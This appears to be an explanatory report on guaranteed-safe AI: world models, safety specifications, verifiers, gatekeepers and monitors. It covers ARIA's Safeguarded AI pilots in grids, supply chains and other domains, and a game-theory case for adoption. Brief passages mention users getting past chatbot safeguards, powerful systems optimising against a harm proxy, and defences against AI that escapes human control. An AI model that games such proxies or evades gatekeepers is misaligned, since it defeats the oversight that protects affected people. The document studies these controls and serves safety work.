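# The first application domains proposed for guaranteed-safe AI

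## How a guaranteed-safe AI system is meant to work

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposed designs for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can cause. Engineers describe the system's surroundings in a mathematical model, state which outcomes are acceptable, and use a program to check whether the AI system's actions would lead only to those outcomes. An action that fails the check does not go ahead. The idea draws on formal verification, in which computer scientists prove properties of programs instead of only testing them, and on the safety engineering used for aircraft and nuclear plants. Its proponents hope to apply it eventually to very capable general AI, but they wanted to try it first in narrower domains, such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials, telecommunications networks and factories.

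Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several of them had already published proposals with much the same structure. The paper starts by criticising the reliance on testing. Developers of large AI models look for dangerous behaviour by putting sets of questions to a model and by asking skilled people to attack it. Both methods find faults, but neither puts a limit on the faults that remain undiscovered. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Similarly, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human taking over probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while the roads stay as they were during the test. If other drivers get used to such cars and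 start driving more aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold.

### The three parts

Engineers first need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. Without one, they can prove things only about the system's outputs. For example, they could prove that a controller never sends a command above a certain voltage, but not that the power stays on. The model has to cover every effect that matters for safety, and any simplifications should be conservative.

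The world model includes two kinds of uncertainty. People can express Bayesian uncertainty as a probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Knightian uncertainty applies when nobody has good grounds for a number, so the model lists what might happen and the proof has to hold for every possibility on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate and readable model of a person would amount to a general AI. They also grade world models from level 0, where the assumptions are left unexamined in the training data, up to models that experts have fully audited or that engineers have derived from physics. People can write the model for an aircraft controller by hand, but machine learning would probably have to supply much of the model for an economy or an ecosystem.

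The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. Unlike the reward that developers commonly train AI systems to maximise, a specification can be fully satisfied, after which there is nothing more to optimise. Some specifications are much harder to write than others. Control engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay inside a safe region, but nobody knows how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, since the harm depends on countless facts about the listener and people disagree about what counts. A convenient proxy for harm may track it well enough until a powerful system starts optimising against the proxy, at which point it can stop being a reliable measure. This difference in difficulty is a large part of the reason for starting in bounded domains.

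The verifier checks whether a proposed action or controller meets the specification within the world model. Its best result comes with a certificate, which is evidence for a claim. A small, trusted program can check this evidence, so no one has to trust whoever produced it. Such evidence can be very hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer may need years to factor a large number, but anyone can quickly check the answer by multiplying the factors. Proofs are similar, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. An opaque AI model can therefore search for proofs, because the checker will reject any bad ones.

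The paper's appendix defines these parts as functions. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution represents Bayesian uncertainty, and the variation among them represents Knightian uncertainty. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

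### A tank and a pump

A water tank can illustrate how the parts work. The tank holds 100 litres, and a pump adds at most 5 litres a minute. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is below 95 litres.

In the world model, the level rises by at most 5 litres in the next minute if the pump is running, and does not rise if the pump is off. The model doesn't need to limit how fast taps draw water out, because that only lowers the level. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

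Suppose the level starts at or below 100. If it is below 95 at a check, the pump may run, and a minute later the level is below 95 + 5 = 100. If it is 95 or more, the pump stays off and the level cannot rise. In both cases the level stays at or below 100 until the next check, when the same argument applies again, and so on for every later minute. The certificate consists of the claim "the level is at most 100" and these two cases, which a checker can verify with one addition and one comparison. The proof covers every permitted starting level and every pattern of water use, which no number of trial runs could do. Real systems need more complex methods, such as barrier certificates, which use a mathematical function to show that a system starting in a safe region cannot cross into a forbidden one.

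If the pump delivers 6 litres in some minute, the controller can read 94.9, run the pump and bring the level to 100.9. The proof's arithmetic is correct, but the proof no longer applies because one of its premises was false. If the engineers know about the stronger pump, they can lower the threshold to 94 and prove the new rule in the same way. If they don't know, the stronger pump is an unmodelled condition, which is a fact about the real system that the world model leaves out or gets wrong. Rain through an open lid would also make the proof inapplicable, as would a gauge that reads 2 litres low, since the controller would then run the pump at a true level of 96.

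The specification is also incomplete, because a controller that never runs the pump satisfies it but leaves the building without water. Anyone who wants a useful system also has to specify success at the task, or at least measure it.

### The gatekeeper

The 95-litre rule doesn't require AI, but an AI system could use forecasts of prices and demand to schedule the pump for when electricity is cheap. Even if people cannot follow the system's reasoning, a simple device between it and the pump can block any command to run the pump when the tank holds 95 litres or more. The same proof about the tank then still holds.

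The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, calls a scaled-up version of this device a gatekeeper, meaning the whole safeguard that lets an AI system act only within verified limits. One person can write the model, specification and proof for a tank in a few minutes, but a national grid would require enormous labour. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed that frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, should do most of this work. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, while others would search for proofs and produce certificates. Developers would also train the controller, usually a neural network, into a form that makes proofs about it easier to find. People would audit the world model, because every later step assumes that it describes the surroundings correctly, and a formally verified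 proof-checker would check the certificates.

Engineers may prove in advance that a controller is safe in every situation the model allows, as with the fixed rule for the tank. Alternatively, the gatekeeper may check each action just before it takes effect, as with the AI scheduler. Checking each action is often easier when there are too many possible situations to cover beforehand, but the verifier must be fast enough to keep up.

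Neither helps if the model is wrong, so the design adds a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model while the system runs. A rise of 6 litres in one minute, for example, would contradict the model. The system then hands over to a backup controller, which gives up some performance for a guarantee that holds in a wider range of conditions. For the tank, the backup can just switch the pump off, but a self-driving car at speed has no such easy option. Dalrymple and colleagues use the car to argue that a backup has to bring the system to a safe state, since cutting out the main controller may itself be dangerous. They also suggest verifying the system for a limited period only, then shutting it down or putting it in a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds.

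### What "guaranteed" means

The guarantee is a proof relative to a model, so things can still go wrong. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, the present director of ARIA's programme, acknowledges that a proof can be no stronger than its specification and assumptions, and that getting those right for a real system remains hard.

Often the proof will only limit the probability of a failure, even within the model. Suppose the pump's maker reports that surges above 5 litres happen in at most one minute in a million, and engineers add this to the world model. The verifier can then no longer prove that the tank never overflows, but it can prove that the chance of an overflow in a day of 1,440 minutes is at most 1,440 in a million, or about 0.14%.

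Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that accounts separately for the chance that the model itself is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a controller with a proof covering *n* steps meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 for each minute of the tank's life, that probability is about 87% for a day and only about 36% for a week. If ε is one in a million, the figure for the week is 99%. These are lower bounds, since a model can be wrong in ways that never make the tank overflow. But ε cannot come from a proof and has to be estimated from measurement, experience and judgement, the same kind of evidence that the method was supposed to improve on. The method does separate the assumptions from the argument that follows from them, which is certain, and it puts the assumptions in writing so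 that other people can challenge them.

Some guaranteed-safe approaches offer weaker assurance than this. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and ask for level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. At those levels, a verifier can at least report, after a finite run, how much it has left unchecked. ARIA's programme originally also accepted level 7, where the verifier would cover every case only if it could run forever, which is a much weaker result than the proof about the tank.

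### Advice, control and ARIA's programme

Most of the first applications concern cyber-physical systems, such as the tank, a power grid or a chain of warehouses, in which software decisions change a physical or operational process. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann distinguishes two ways to use certified AI in these systems. In decision support, the AI system produces a plan with a certificate, and a person decides whether to act on it. In autonomous control, the system acts by itself, and the guarantee has to cover the controller, the monitor and the backup working together. A caretaker who gets a certified pumping schedule may notice that the lid is open and it is raining, which the model leaves out. The caretaker may also ignore the schedule, in which case the certificate does not cover what happens next. Autonomous control avoids this second problem, but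 it also removes the person who might notice what the model leaves out.

ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to find out whether a gatekeeper can work in practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where AI would perform better and more robustly than existing operations, and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He divided the programme into three technical areas. TA1, Scaffolding, was to build the languages and software for writing models and checking certificates. TA2, Machine Learning, was to train AI to write the models, find the proofs and control the systems. TA3, Applications, was to put the results to use,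 starting with small pilots to gather requirements and draft models in particular domains. ARIA later cancelled the machine-learning area, and the applications track has been called TA2 since Ammann's thesis of May 2026.

### Four views on where to begin

People disagree about where to apply guaranteed-safe AI first. Dalrymple originally proposed bounded physical and logistical systems that people already understand well enough to model, to be chosen by seven criteria. Another argument for starting there is commercial. If certified AI earns enough money in these domains, companies and governments will have a reason to accept the method for more powerful AI, rather than seeing it only as a cost. Others would start with software, because a program is already a formal object and the model has to include much less of the world. ARIA has also moved toward software, with cybersecurity as its initial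 focus. Still others think guarantees about the physical world will never be worth much in any domain, because every real system has far too many details, such as a pump, a gauge or an open lid, to write down.

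## The case for starting with bounded physical and logistical systems

Dalrymple planned the applications track to answer two common doubts about safety guarantees for AI. Some people thought such guarantees would never work. Others thought they might work but would take too long and be worth too little, so companies would use ordinary frontier models instead. A certified AI system doing a useful job for a real organisation would answer both doubts.

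Proponents argue for starting with electricity networks, supply chains, factories and similar systems because engineers understand them well enough to write a world model, and because running them slightly better is worth a great deal of money. Operators mostly keep AI away from important decisions in these systems because they cannot rely on it. A guarantee would provide that reliability, so operators would have business reasons to want it whether or not they worried about more powerful AI.

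Some people who work in these domains agree that reliability is the obstacle. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), electricity system operators have not adopted multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn to coordinate by trial and error, because it lacks safety guarantees. In *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure*, the AI company Mind Foundry similarly expects AI products for bridges and tunnels to struggle or fail unless customers and regulators get some assurance that the software will make the right decisions. But ARIA paid both teams to work on this problem, so they have an interest in reliability being the main obstacle. Operators may also hold back because of cost, old software or regulation, and a proof would not help much with those.

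Proponents chose physical systems for reasons other than ease of modelling. In the August 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. He left it out because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change people's minds about what is possible.

### The seven criteria

The call lists seven criteria, and Dalrymple expected a good first domain to meet all of them.

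Scalability means the domain offers the same kind of problem in many sizes. Dalrymple had earlier described five increasing sizes, n1 to n5. At n1 the problem is almost trivial, and at n2 a person can solve it exactly with some ingenuity. At n3 the problem matters in practice, but today's methods handle it routinely. Those methods reach their limits at n4, and solving it at n5 would transform the industry.

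Delivery routing problems can get much larger while the rules stay the same, so researchers can check a new method against known answers on small cases and then see where it fails as the cases grow. A van with three parcels can visit the addresses in 6 different orders, which the driver can compare by hand. With ten parcels there are about 3.6 million orders, and with twenty there are about 2.4 billion billion, although routing software can find good routes without trying them all. A company with thousands of vans and timed deliveries has a far larger problem. A household robot's task can't be scaled up in the same way, because going from an empty kitchen to a busy one adds new kinds of things, such as a toddler, a dog and a wet floor, and someone has to model each of them from scratch.

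The domain should also be known in principle, meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and it can be measured in enough detail. Dalrymple wanted the difficulty to come from "a lot of moving parts". Supply chains fit this description. It is easy to describe how a pallet gets from a lorry to a shelf, but hard to manage millions of pallets and thousands of lorries, with a deadline for each. *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, by HASH, the start-up that leads the supply-chain pilot, also describes decades of theory that modellers can use. One result of this theory is process mining, which automatically derives a model of a process from data.

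ARIA's list of possible domains also includes models of non-infectious disease across a population, and many of these would fail. For example, researchers still disagree about what causes depression, so a model of how a new policy would affect depression rates would rest partly on guesses. Nobody knows which equations to solve, so a faster computer would not help. Dalrymple was more willing to accept a domain whose equations are known but very slow to solve, though he preferred domains with moving parts.

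Even settled science may not allow useful predictions. A domain is predictable in principle if small errors in measuring its present state do not make the forecast useless. Water supply is predictable in this sense. If the gauge on a tank reads one litre too low, the forecast of tomorrow's level will also be one litre too low, provided the model's flows are correct. The weather several weeks ahead is not predictable in this sense, because small errors grow too large. If an error in the measured state of the atmosphere doubled every two days, it would be about a thousand times as large after 20 days.

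Guarantees are commercially valuable largely because some uses of AI require high trust. A mistake in balancing the grid can cut power to a whole region, so an operator has good reason to demand proof before letting AI make decisions. An advertiser has much less reason, since a badly chosen advert does little harm and companies already let AI choose adverts without proof. Dalrymple set advertising, sales, media and entertainment apart from the business uses where reliability matters.

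The bias criterion requires data and models without systematic distortion, or a plan for dealing with it. This matters partly because frontier models would help write the world model and could introduce prejudices from internet text. Radio engineering meets the criterion easily because signal strength depends almost entirely on physical features such as masts and buildings. Crime prediction does not meet it easily, because police records show where officers made arrests. A model built from those records may lead police to send more officers to the same streets, and the extra arrests would then seem to confirm its predictions. Dalrymple warned that bias can hide in both the parameters and the structure of such a model, even when the model is fully transparent.

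Large-scale relevance means that full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds in total. Dalrymple had earlier set the threshold at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Ammann returned to that figure in 2026. The two thresholds are close, since £300 million a year adds up to £3 billion over ten years. Maintaining Britain's bridges could qualify. Mind Foundry puts UK spending on bridges and similar structures at £1.5 billion a year, so AI would have to save a fifth of that to reach £300 million. The water tank in a single building fails the test however good its proof, because it can save at most part of one electricity bill.

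The last criterion is an existing baseline, meaning a method operators use today that the new system can be compared with. A grid control room has one, because its staff and software already match supply to demand. Long-term research planning, which is also on ARIA's list, has none that allows a fair comparison. A committee may choose ten projects out of a hundred, wait years for the results and never find out what the other ninety would have produced. There is also some tension between having a good baseline and having room for improvement, because existing methods have to work well enough at n3 to serve as a comparison but badly enough at n5 that someone would pay for a better one.

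### How the main domains score

Most of ARIA's pilots were in the five domains below. A score of 2 means the domain clearly meets the criterion, 1 means it meets it partly or only for some uses, and 0 means it does not meet it. The scores are judgements made for this report and do not come from ARIA.

| Criterion | Electricity grid balancing | Supply chains | Clinical trials | Telecommunications | Manufacturing |
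|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | 2: networks range from a few connections to a whole country | 2: one warehouse can grow into a global network | 1: teams can add patients and sites, but each drug brings new biology | 2: one mast can grow into a national network | 2: one machine can grow into a whole plant |
| Known in principle | 2: the physics of circuits is settled | 2: goods move by simple rules, with decades of theory | 1: the statistics are settled, but the drug's effect is not | 2: engineers understand radio and data traffic well | 1: established chemistry is well understood, living cells less so |
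| Predictable in principle | 1: wind and solar output depend on the weather | 1: demand and disruption often start outside the chain | 1: groups are more predictable than single patients | 1: signals change quickly as users move | 2: engineers design most processes to be stable |
| Need for high trust | 2: a mistake can black out a region | 1: high for medicines, low for most parcels | 2: mistakes can harm patients | 1: high for emergency calls, lower for most traffic | 2: mistakes can cause explosions or spoil medicines |
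| Bias | 2: most data come from meters and sensors | 1: sales records miss what customers wanted but could not buy | 1: volunteers may differ from later patients | 2: most data are physical measurements | 2: most data come from sensors |
| Large-scale relevance | 2: small savings apply to a whole country's power | 2: small savings apply to huge volumes of goods | 2: faster trials can bring drugs to patients sooner | 1: savings on transmitter energy alone may be too small | 1: the total is large, but each plant needs its own model |
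| Existing baseline | 2: control rooms already use optimisation software | 2: planners already use forecasts and stock rules | 2: standard trial designs allow a comparison | 2: networks already allocate channels automatically | 2: plants already have automatic controllers |

A domain should meet every criterion, so one serious weakness matters more than a high total score. Grid balancing meets the criteria best, and its main difficulty is the weather. Clinical trials meet them worst, because trials exist to discover something nobody knows yet. A guarantee about a trial is therefore more likely to cover its statistical design than the drug's effect.

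The criteria also omit two things that a guaranteed-safe system needs. One is a safety specification that people can agree on. Engineers could model a grid perfectly and still disagree about which district should lose power first in a shortage. The other is a safe backup. A factory can often stop its machines when the monitor finds a problem, but a grid has to keep running.

### Forecasts, epidemics and decision support

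ARIA's list of areas to explore has twenty headings, and some of them fit its criteria poorly. Weather forecasting, for example, has settled physics, great value and a very good baseline, but the weather is unpredictable beyond a couple of weeks. Applying the predictability criterion to the user's question rather than to the whole system solves part of this problem. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Leeds at noon in three weeks' time, but they can estimate how much rain usually falls there in November, which may be all a reservoir manager needs.

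Epidemiology is a harder case, partly because small errors in a growth rate compound. If infections double every three days but modellers think they double every four, then after 24 days infections have grown 256-fold and the forecast only 64-fold. People also change their behaviour when they hear about an outbreak, and scientists have no settled theory of how much. Case counts depend on who gets tested, so the data may be biased.

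In the call, Dalrymple proposed epidemic models for decision support. He applied the same seven criteria to such advice and to autonomous control, but there is a reasonable case for relaxing some of them for advice. Poor predictability is less of a problem when a person with other sources of information makes the decision. Given a forecast of 2,000 to 9,000 hospital patients, a controller would have to prepare for 9,000 every time, which is inefficient, while a health official can phone the hospitals, look at a rival forecast or wait two days for better data.

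Unsettled science is harder to set aside, because when experts disagree, the official has no better model than the AI system does. Modellers can treat the disagreement as Knightian uncertainty and look for a plan that works under every serious theory. But such a plan may not exist, or may be too cautious for anyone to adopt. Bias needs as much attention as before, since the official may share it or miss it.

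Advice can also do more harm than automatic control. A wrong forecast that leads to a national lockdown does far more harm than a pump that runs for a minute too long. People can reject bad advice only if they have enough time and knowledge to recognise it, which is difficult in a domain chosen for its many interacting parts. A bridge engineer with six months to plan repairs can check a recommendation, but a control-room operator with thirty seconds and ten thousand devices can't, so a tool that advises this operator should meet the same standard as one that acts alone.

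ARIA has since changed how it chooses domains. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann still requires applications to be valuable, but she also looks for ones that extend what formal methods can do, for example by covering new kinds of system or bringing verified results closer to real use. Her examples still include grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. The seven criteria favour domains that people already know how to model, whereas Ammann gives credit for modelling something difficult, so an epidemic model might have a better chance of being chosen now than in 2024.

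### The call of August 2024

Dalrymple had planned to fund applications last, but moved them forward after readers of his thesis questioned whether the tools would suit real users. ARIA published the funding call on 7 August 2024. Dalrymple offered £5.4 million, split among about ten teams, for pilots of 12 to 15 months that had to finish by the end of March 2026.

Product developers and end users could apply. Product developers would study a domain, find out what its operators needed and draft models of it. They also had to find data or simulators, design ways of evaluating controllers and work out a credible route to deployment. End users, organisations that might one day run the finished system, would supply information and feedback and help to establish the baseline.

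The teams wrote their models and specifications by hand or looked for existing ones, because ARIA's AI tools for this were not ready. Dalrymple also asked for a "curriculum", a series of test problems graded from simple to complex, which put the idea of the ladder into practice. The rest of the programme would use these problems as benchmarks, and ARIA promised to tailor its AI systems to them. Tailoring would have made the systems more useful in the chosen domains, but their success on the test problems would have been weaker evidence of how well they would work in other domains.

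As a stretch goal, Dalrymple wanted an operator to be using a safeguarded AI system in its real operations by 2028. The pilots could not achieve this alone. In a second phase, which ARIA later cancelled, two to four teams were to share about £8 million and build working products. The pilots can still provide evidence about whether these domains can be modelled and whether people want the product, but they were never meant to show that certified AI outperforms the baseline.

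### Three pilots outside the main domains

ARIA funded nine teams. Six worked on energy, supply chains, trials, telecommunications or manufacturing, and the other three chose automated driving, ageing infrastructure and business processes.

According to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the driving team received £460,000 to study how frontier AI could be part of a complete automated driving system. Simon Burton, a professor of systems safety, leads the project, SAFER-ADS, which uses only simulated roads. The team is examining how the safety argument changes as AI moves from narrow tasks, such as classifying objects, to broader functions. It is also preparing a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) compatible with the car industry's existing standards.

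Driving needs high trust and has great commercial value, but it is hardly a bounded system, because new kinds of obstacle and rare combinations of conditions keep turning up, as they do in the household robot's kitchen. Zou (2026), a member of the team, argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can predict well and still be inadequate for assurance. It may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but engineers need to know what would happen to a particular car if visibility worsened. Suppose the human drivers in the training data slowed down in fog and rarely crashed. A model that learned only that crashes are rare in fog could treat fog as harmless, and a car that kept its speed would then be in danger.

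Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a different kind of world model to deal with this. They build it on structural causal models, in which an equation gives each quantity in terms of its causes. An engineer can change one cause, such as visibility, and work out the consequences while holding the car's speed fixed. The model also includes probabilities and fixed constraints, and describes the conditions under which the system can operate safely. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method by analysing driving hazards and deriving safety requirements, but this falls well short of proving that a car is safe. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, also recommend causal models, but expect these and other extensions to reduce the gap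 between AI and conventional safety-critical systems, not close it.

Mind Foundry and the engineering firm WSP chose Britain's 100,000 road and rail bridges and similar structures, which are on average over 50 years old, as their application domain. They hope to build AI agents that collect inspection data, predict how structures will deteriorate and plan repairs with human experts. Their task for ARIA is to set out a curriculum of high-stakes uses for which other researchers can develop safeguards. Engineers from Leeds City Council and Network Rail are on the steering committee.

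An AI system for bridge maintenance can start with one bridge and expand to thousands, and repairs usually happen slowly enough for an engineer to check its advice. The main weakness is measurement, because an inspector can photograph a crack but cannot easily see corrosion inside the concrete, so a forecast may start from a wrong estimate of the bridge's condition. Mind Foundry already sells an AI-based inspection tool and reports that WSP used it to cut inspection time by 30%, so the sector is open to some uses of AI without a formal guarantee. A guarantee would matter more for deciding which repairs can wait.

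Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker at the University of Oxford lead the pilot on business processes, the steps by which an organisation handles things such as an order, an insurance claim or a patient referral. They plan to represent these processes as probabilistic models and use a program called PRISM to check AI-based systems against safety benchmarks. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists PRISM among the mature tools for verifying systems that behave partly at random. Herbert and Sharp had already tried it on business processes in *Using stochastic model checking to provision complex business services* (2012), where they translated part of a standard notation for such processes into PRISM and applied the method to a medical case.

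For example, suppose an AI system sends 2% of a hospital's urgent referrals to the wrong desk, and each day the staff there forward 90% of the ones they hold. The chance that an urgent referral is still at the wrong desk after two days is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 5,000. If the specification allows one in 1,000, the process passes the check.

A model checker can do the same for processes with many more branches and loops, but the number of possible states grows quickly. If each referral can be at any of five stages, ten referrals together have 5¹⁰ possible states, or nearly 10 million. The result also depends on the 2% figure. If the hospital changes its forms and the AI system starts sending 20% of urgent referrals to the wrong desk, the chance of a long delay rises to one in 500, and the process no longer meets its specification.

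## The case for using commercial value to spread the method

Dalrymple hoped that certified AI systems would earn enough to change how rival AI developers and governments behave towards each other. If such systems made money in grids and supply chains, people would see that they could have safety without giving up most of the benefits of AI. Rivals might then agree to use superhuman AI only behind quantitative guarantees, at least for a while. Meanwhile, researchers would use guaranteed-safe systems to build defences against AI that has escaped human control. Once the defences were good enough, everyone could use superhuman AI agents freely.

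Dalrymple called this his "most aspirational theory of change". He thought it would work if scientists came to agree that the defences would take less than 15 years to build, and that certified AI would meanwhile bring in more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He supported these figures with a simple game theory model.

### The game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose between guaranteed-safe AI and mainstream AI. A player who wins the race with mainstream AI that works as intended gets a payoff of 1. If there is an accident, both get 0. A player who loses to a rival's mainstream AI that works as intended gets 0.1. A player who loses to a guaranteed-safe design is hardly worse off than if it had won, because Dalrymple assumes that the design's owner would share the benefits.

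He sets the chance of an accident at 50% if mainstream AI wins and 0.6% if a guaranteed-safe design wins. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival has only a 5% chance of winning, while two players who make the same choice have equal chances. If both choose mainstream AI, each player's expected value is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.28.

The value of choosing safety depends on how long the research takes, *T* years, and on the share of unconstrained AI's value that certified AI earns in the meantime, α₀. After *T* years the players get the full value. Dalrymple discounts later income by 5.33% a year, the main US interest rate when he was writing, so the overall share is

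α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

With ten years of research, γᵀ is about 0.59, so about 59% of the total value of unconstrained AI comes after the first ten years. If certified AI earns 16.9% of the value from those first ten years, α is about 66%.

The table gives one player's expected payoff. Dalrymple published the payoffs in the last column, and the others follow from his formulas. The middle column is an invented example.

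| This player's choice, then the rival's | 30 years, 3% | 20 years, 10% | 10 years, 16.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Safe, mainstream | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream, safe | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mainstream, mainstream | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Type of game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, the players have no reason to want an agreement, because both do better when both race (0.28) than when both choose safety (0.23). In a prisoner's dilemma, shown in the middle column, both would prefer an agreement, but each does better by breaking it. A player who races gets 0.50 instead of 0.41 if the rival chooses safety, and 0.28 instead of 0.07 if the rival races.

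The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In this game, a player does best by choosing safety if they expect the rival to do so (0.66 against 0.51), and by racing if they expect the rival to race. Mutual safety and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players break an agreement out of fear in a stag hunt, but out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma, and Dalrymple's strategy was to remove the greed.

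With Dalrymple's numbers, the game is a deadlock when α is below about 28% and a stag hunt when it is above about 51%. His chart plots three points. He thought people in 2024 expected 30 years of research and a 3% share, which gives an α of 23%, a deadlock. He thought they would expect 13 years and 6% after a successful programme, and that the reality would be 10 years and about 20%. These give α values of 54% and 68%, both stag hunts. ARIA's written description of the chart puts the boundaries at about 26% and 50% "economic competitiveness", which seems to contradict the plotted points. Those percentages make sense if they refer to α, while the points show α₀.

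### Time matters more than revenue

Revenue affects α surprisingly little. If certified AI earned nothing during 13 years of research, α would still be just under 51%, barely enough for a stag hunt. If the research took 30 years, a 20% share would give only a prisoner's dilemma, and certified AI would need 37% to do better. A profitable grid controller would therefore change the game mainly by leading people to expect the research to finish sooner. It might, but running a grid well is only weak evidence about how long it will take to defend humanity against rogue AI.

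Revenue matters more if the research might fail. Suppose the research takes ten years if it succeeds, and the players are left with certified AI forever if it doesn't. They need to be about 85% confident of success before the game becomes a stag hunt if certified AI earns nothing, but only about 64% confident if it earns 20%. This is probably the best argument for the commercial strategy within the model, since the players still have revenue if the research fails.

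The result also depends heavily on what the players believe about accidents. Dalrymple set the risk at 50% because that was the least confident position between the two outcomes, rather than estimating it from evidence. With ten years of research and a 20% share, the players need to put the risk above about 33% for the game to be a stag hunt. A company that puts it at 10% faces a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is lower for more patient players, and falls to about 9% at a discount rate of 1% a year. But a company that discounts at 12% a year faces a prisoner's dilemma even if it accepts the 50% figure.

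Reaching a stag hunt would not be enough to ensure cooperation either. At the ten-year point in the table, a player should choose safety only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will do the same. With 13 years and 6%, it would have to be about 87% sure. *Escaping the State of Nature* adds that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows, and the real race has more than two players.

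### What infrastructure revenue measures

Dalrymple's α₀ is a share of everything that unconstrained AI would earn, including AI much more capable than today's. The August 2024 call had an easier goal, which was to refute the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would provide no economic value beyond mainstream AI. One successful product could refute that claim even if α₀ were close to zero.

Suppose unconstrained AI would earn £1 trillion a year worldwide. A 6% share of that is £60 billion. If each domain were worth £300 million a year, which is within the range Ammann asks for, certified AI would need 200 domains to reach that share. It would need far fewer if the £300 million counts only British savings. Britain has roughly 3% of the world economy, so the same system might save £10 billion a year worldwide, and six domains would be enough.

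But these domains leave out much of what makes general AI valuable. A laboratory that gave up its uncertified models would lose customers who use them for programming, writing and research, and a certified grid controller can't do those jobs. If conventional software could save a grid as much, players would get the savings whether or not they gave up mainstream AI, so the savings would be no reason to choose safety.

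The value estimates are hard to check, because neither Dalrymple nor Ammann shows how any domain would reach the hundreds of millions of pounds a year they ask for. Mind Foundry's £1.5 billion for bridges is spending, not savings. An independent estimate would also have to include only the savings that depend on the guarantee. For example, if better control of a network saved £300 million a year, existing software might achieve £150 million of that, and operators might trust well-tested AI without a guarantee to save another £75 million, so the guarantee would be worth the remaining £75 million a year.

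### Would anyone pay for a proof?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that customers will pay for safety. It models an AI provider that sells access to other firms. These firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer AI, and competition among the firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. A grid operator that has to pay for blackouts closely resembles these firms, but it would have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that mostly harms other people.

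A proof also has to be worth the effort of producing it. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that is simple to implement and does little to reduce a model's general capabilities. The paper's method adds synthetic data to training that developers already do. Guaranteed-safe AI requires much more work in each new domain, though the human effort may fall greatly if AI can do most of that work.

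Regulators could make the work worthwhile by accepting proofs as evidence, and aviation provides a precedent. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the industry's software standard, lets manufacturers use formal methods in place of some of the usual tests and reviews. But DO-333 concerns whether software meets its requirements. A regulator of electricity or medicine would also have to accept the world model, which is the hardest part to check.

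Insurers might also reward proofs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if governments required frontier AI companies to insure against catastrophes, insurers would enforce minimum safety measures. The result would depend on how the requirement is designed and who is legally liable for harm. An insurer could offer a lower premium for a certificate only if it could estimate how much the certificate reduced expected claims.

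Procurement rules could have a similar effect. If an operator scores bids only on price and performance, a supplier that spends money on proofs will lose to one that doesn't. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A buyer needs good reason to believe that a certificate applies to the version of the system it is buying. The supplier may also need to prove its claim without revealing private data. ARIA is funding work on these problems, which suggests that a valid proof won't be enough to persuade buyers.

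### From one sector to a race between laboratories

Even a large market for certified infrastructure might not change the AI race. Frontier models would write the proofs, so the laboratories could earn extra income by selling those models to the certified sector while still selling uncertified AI to everyone else.

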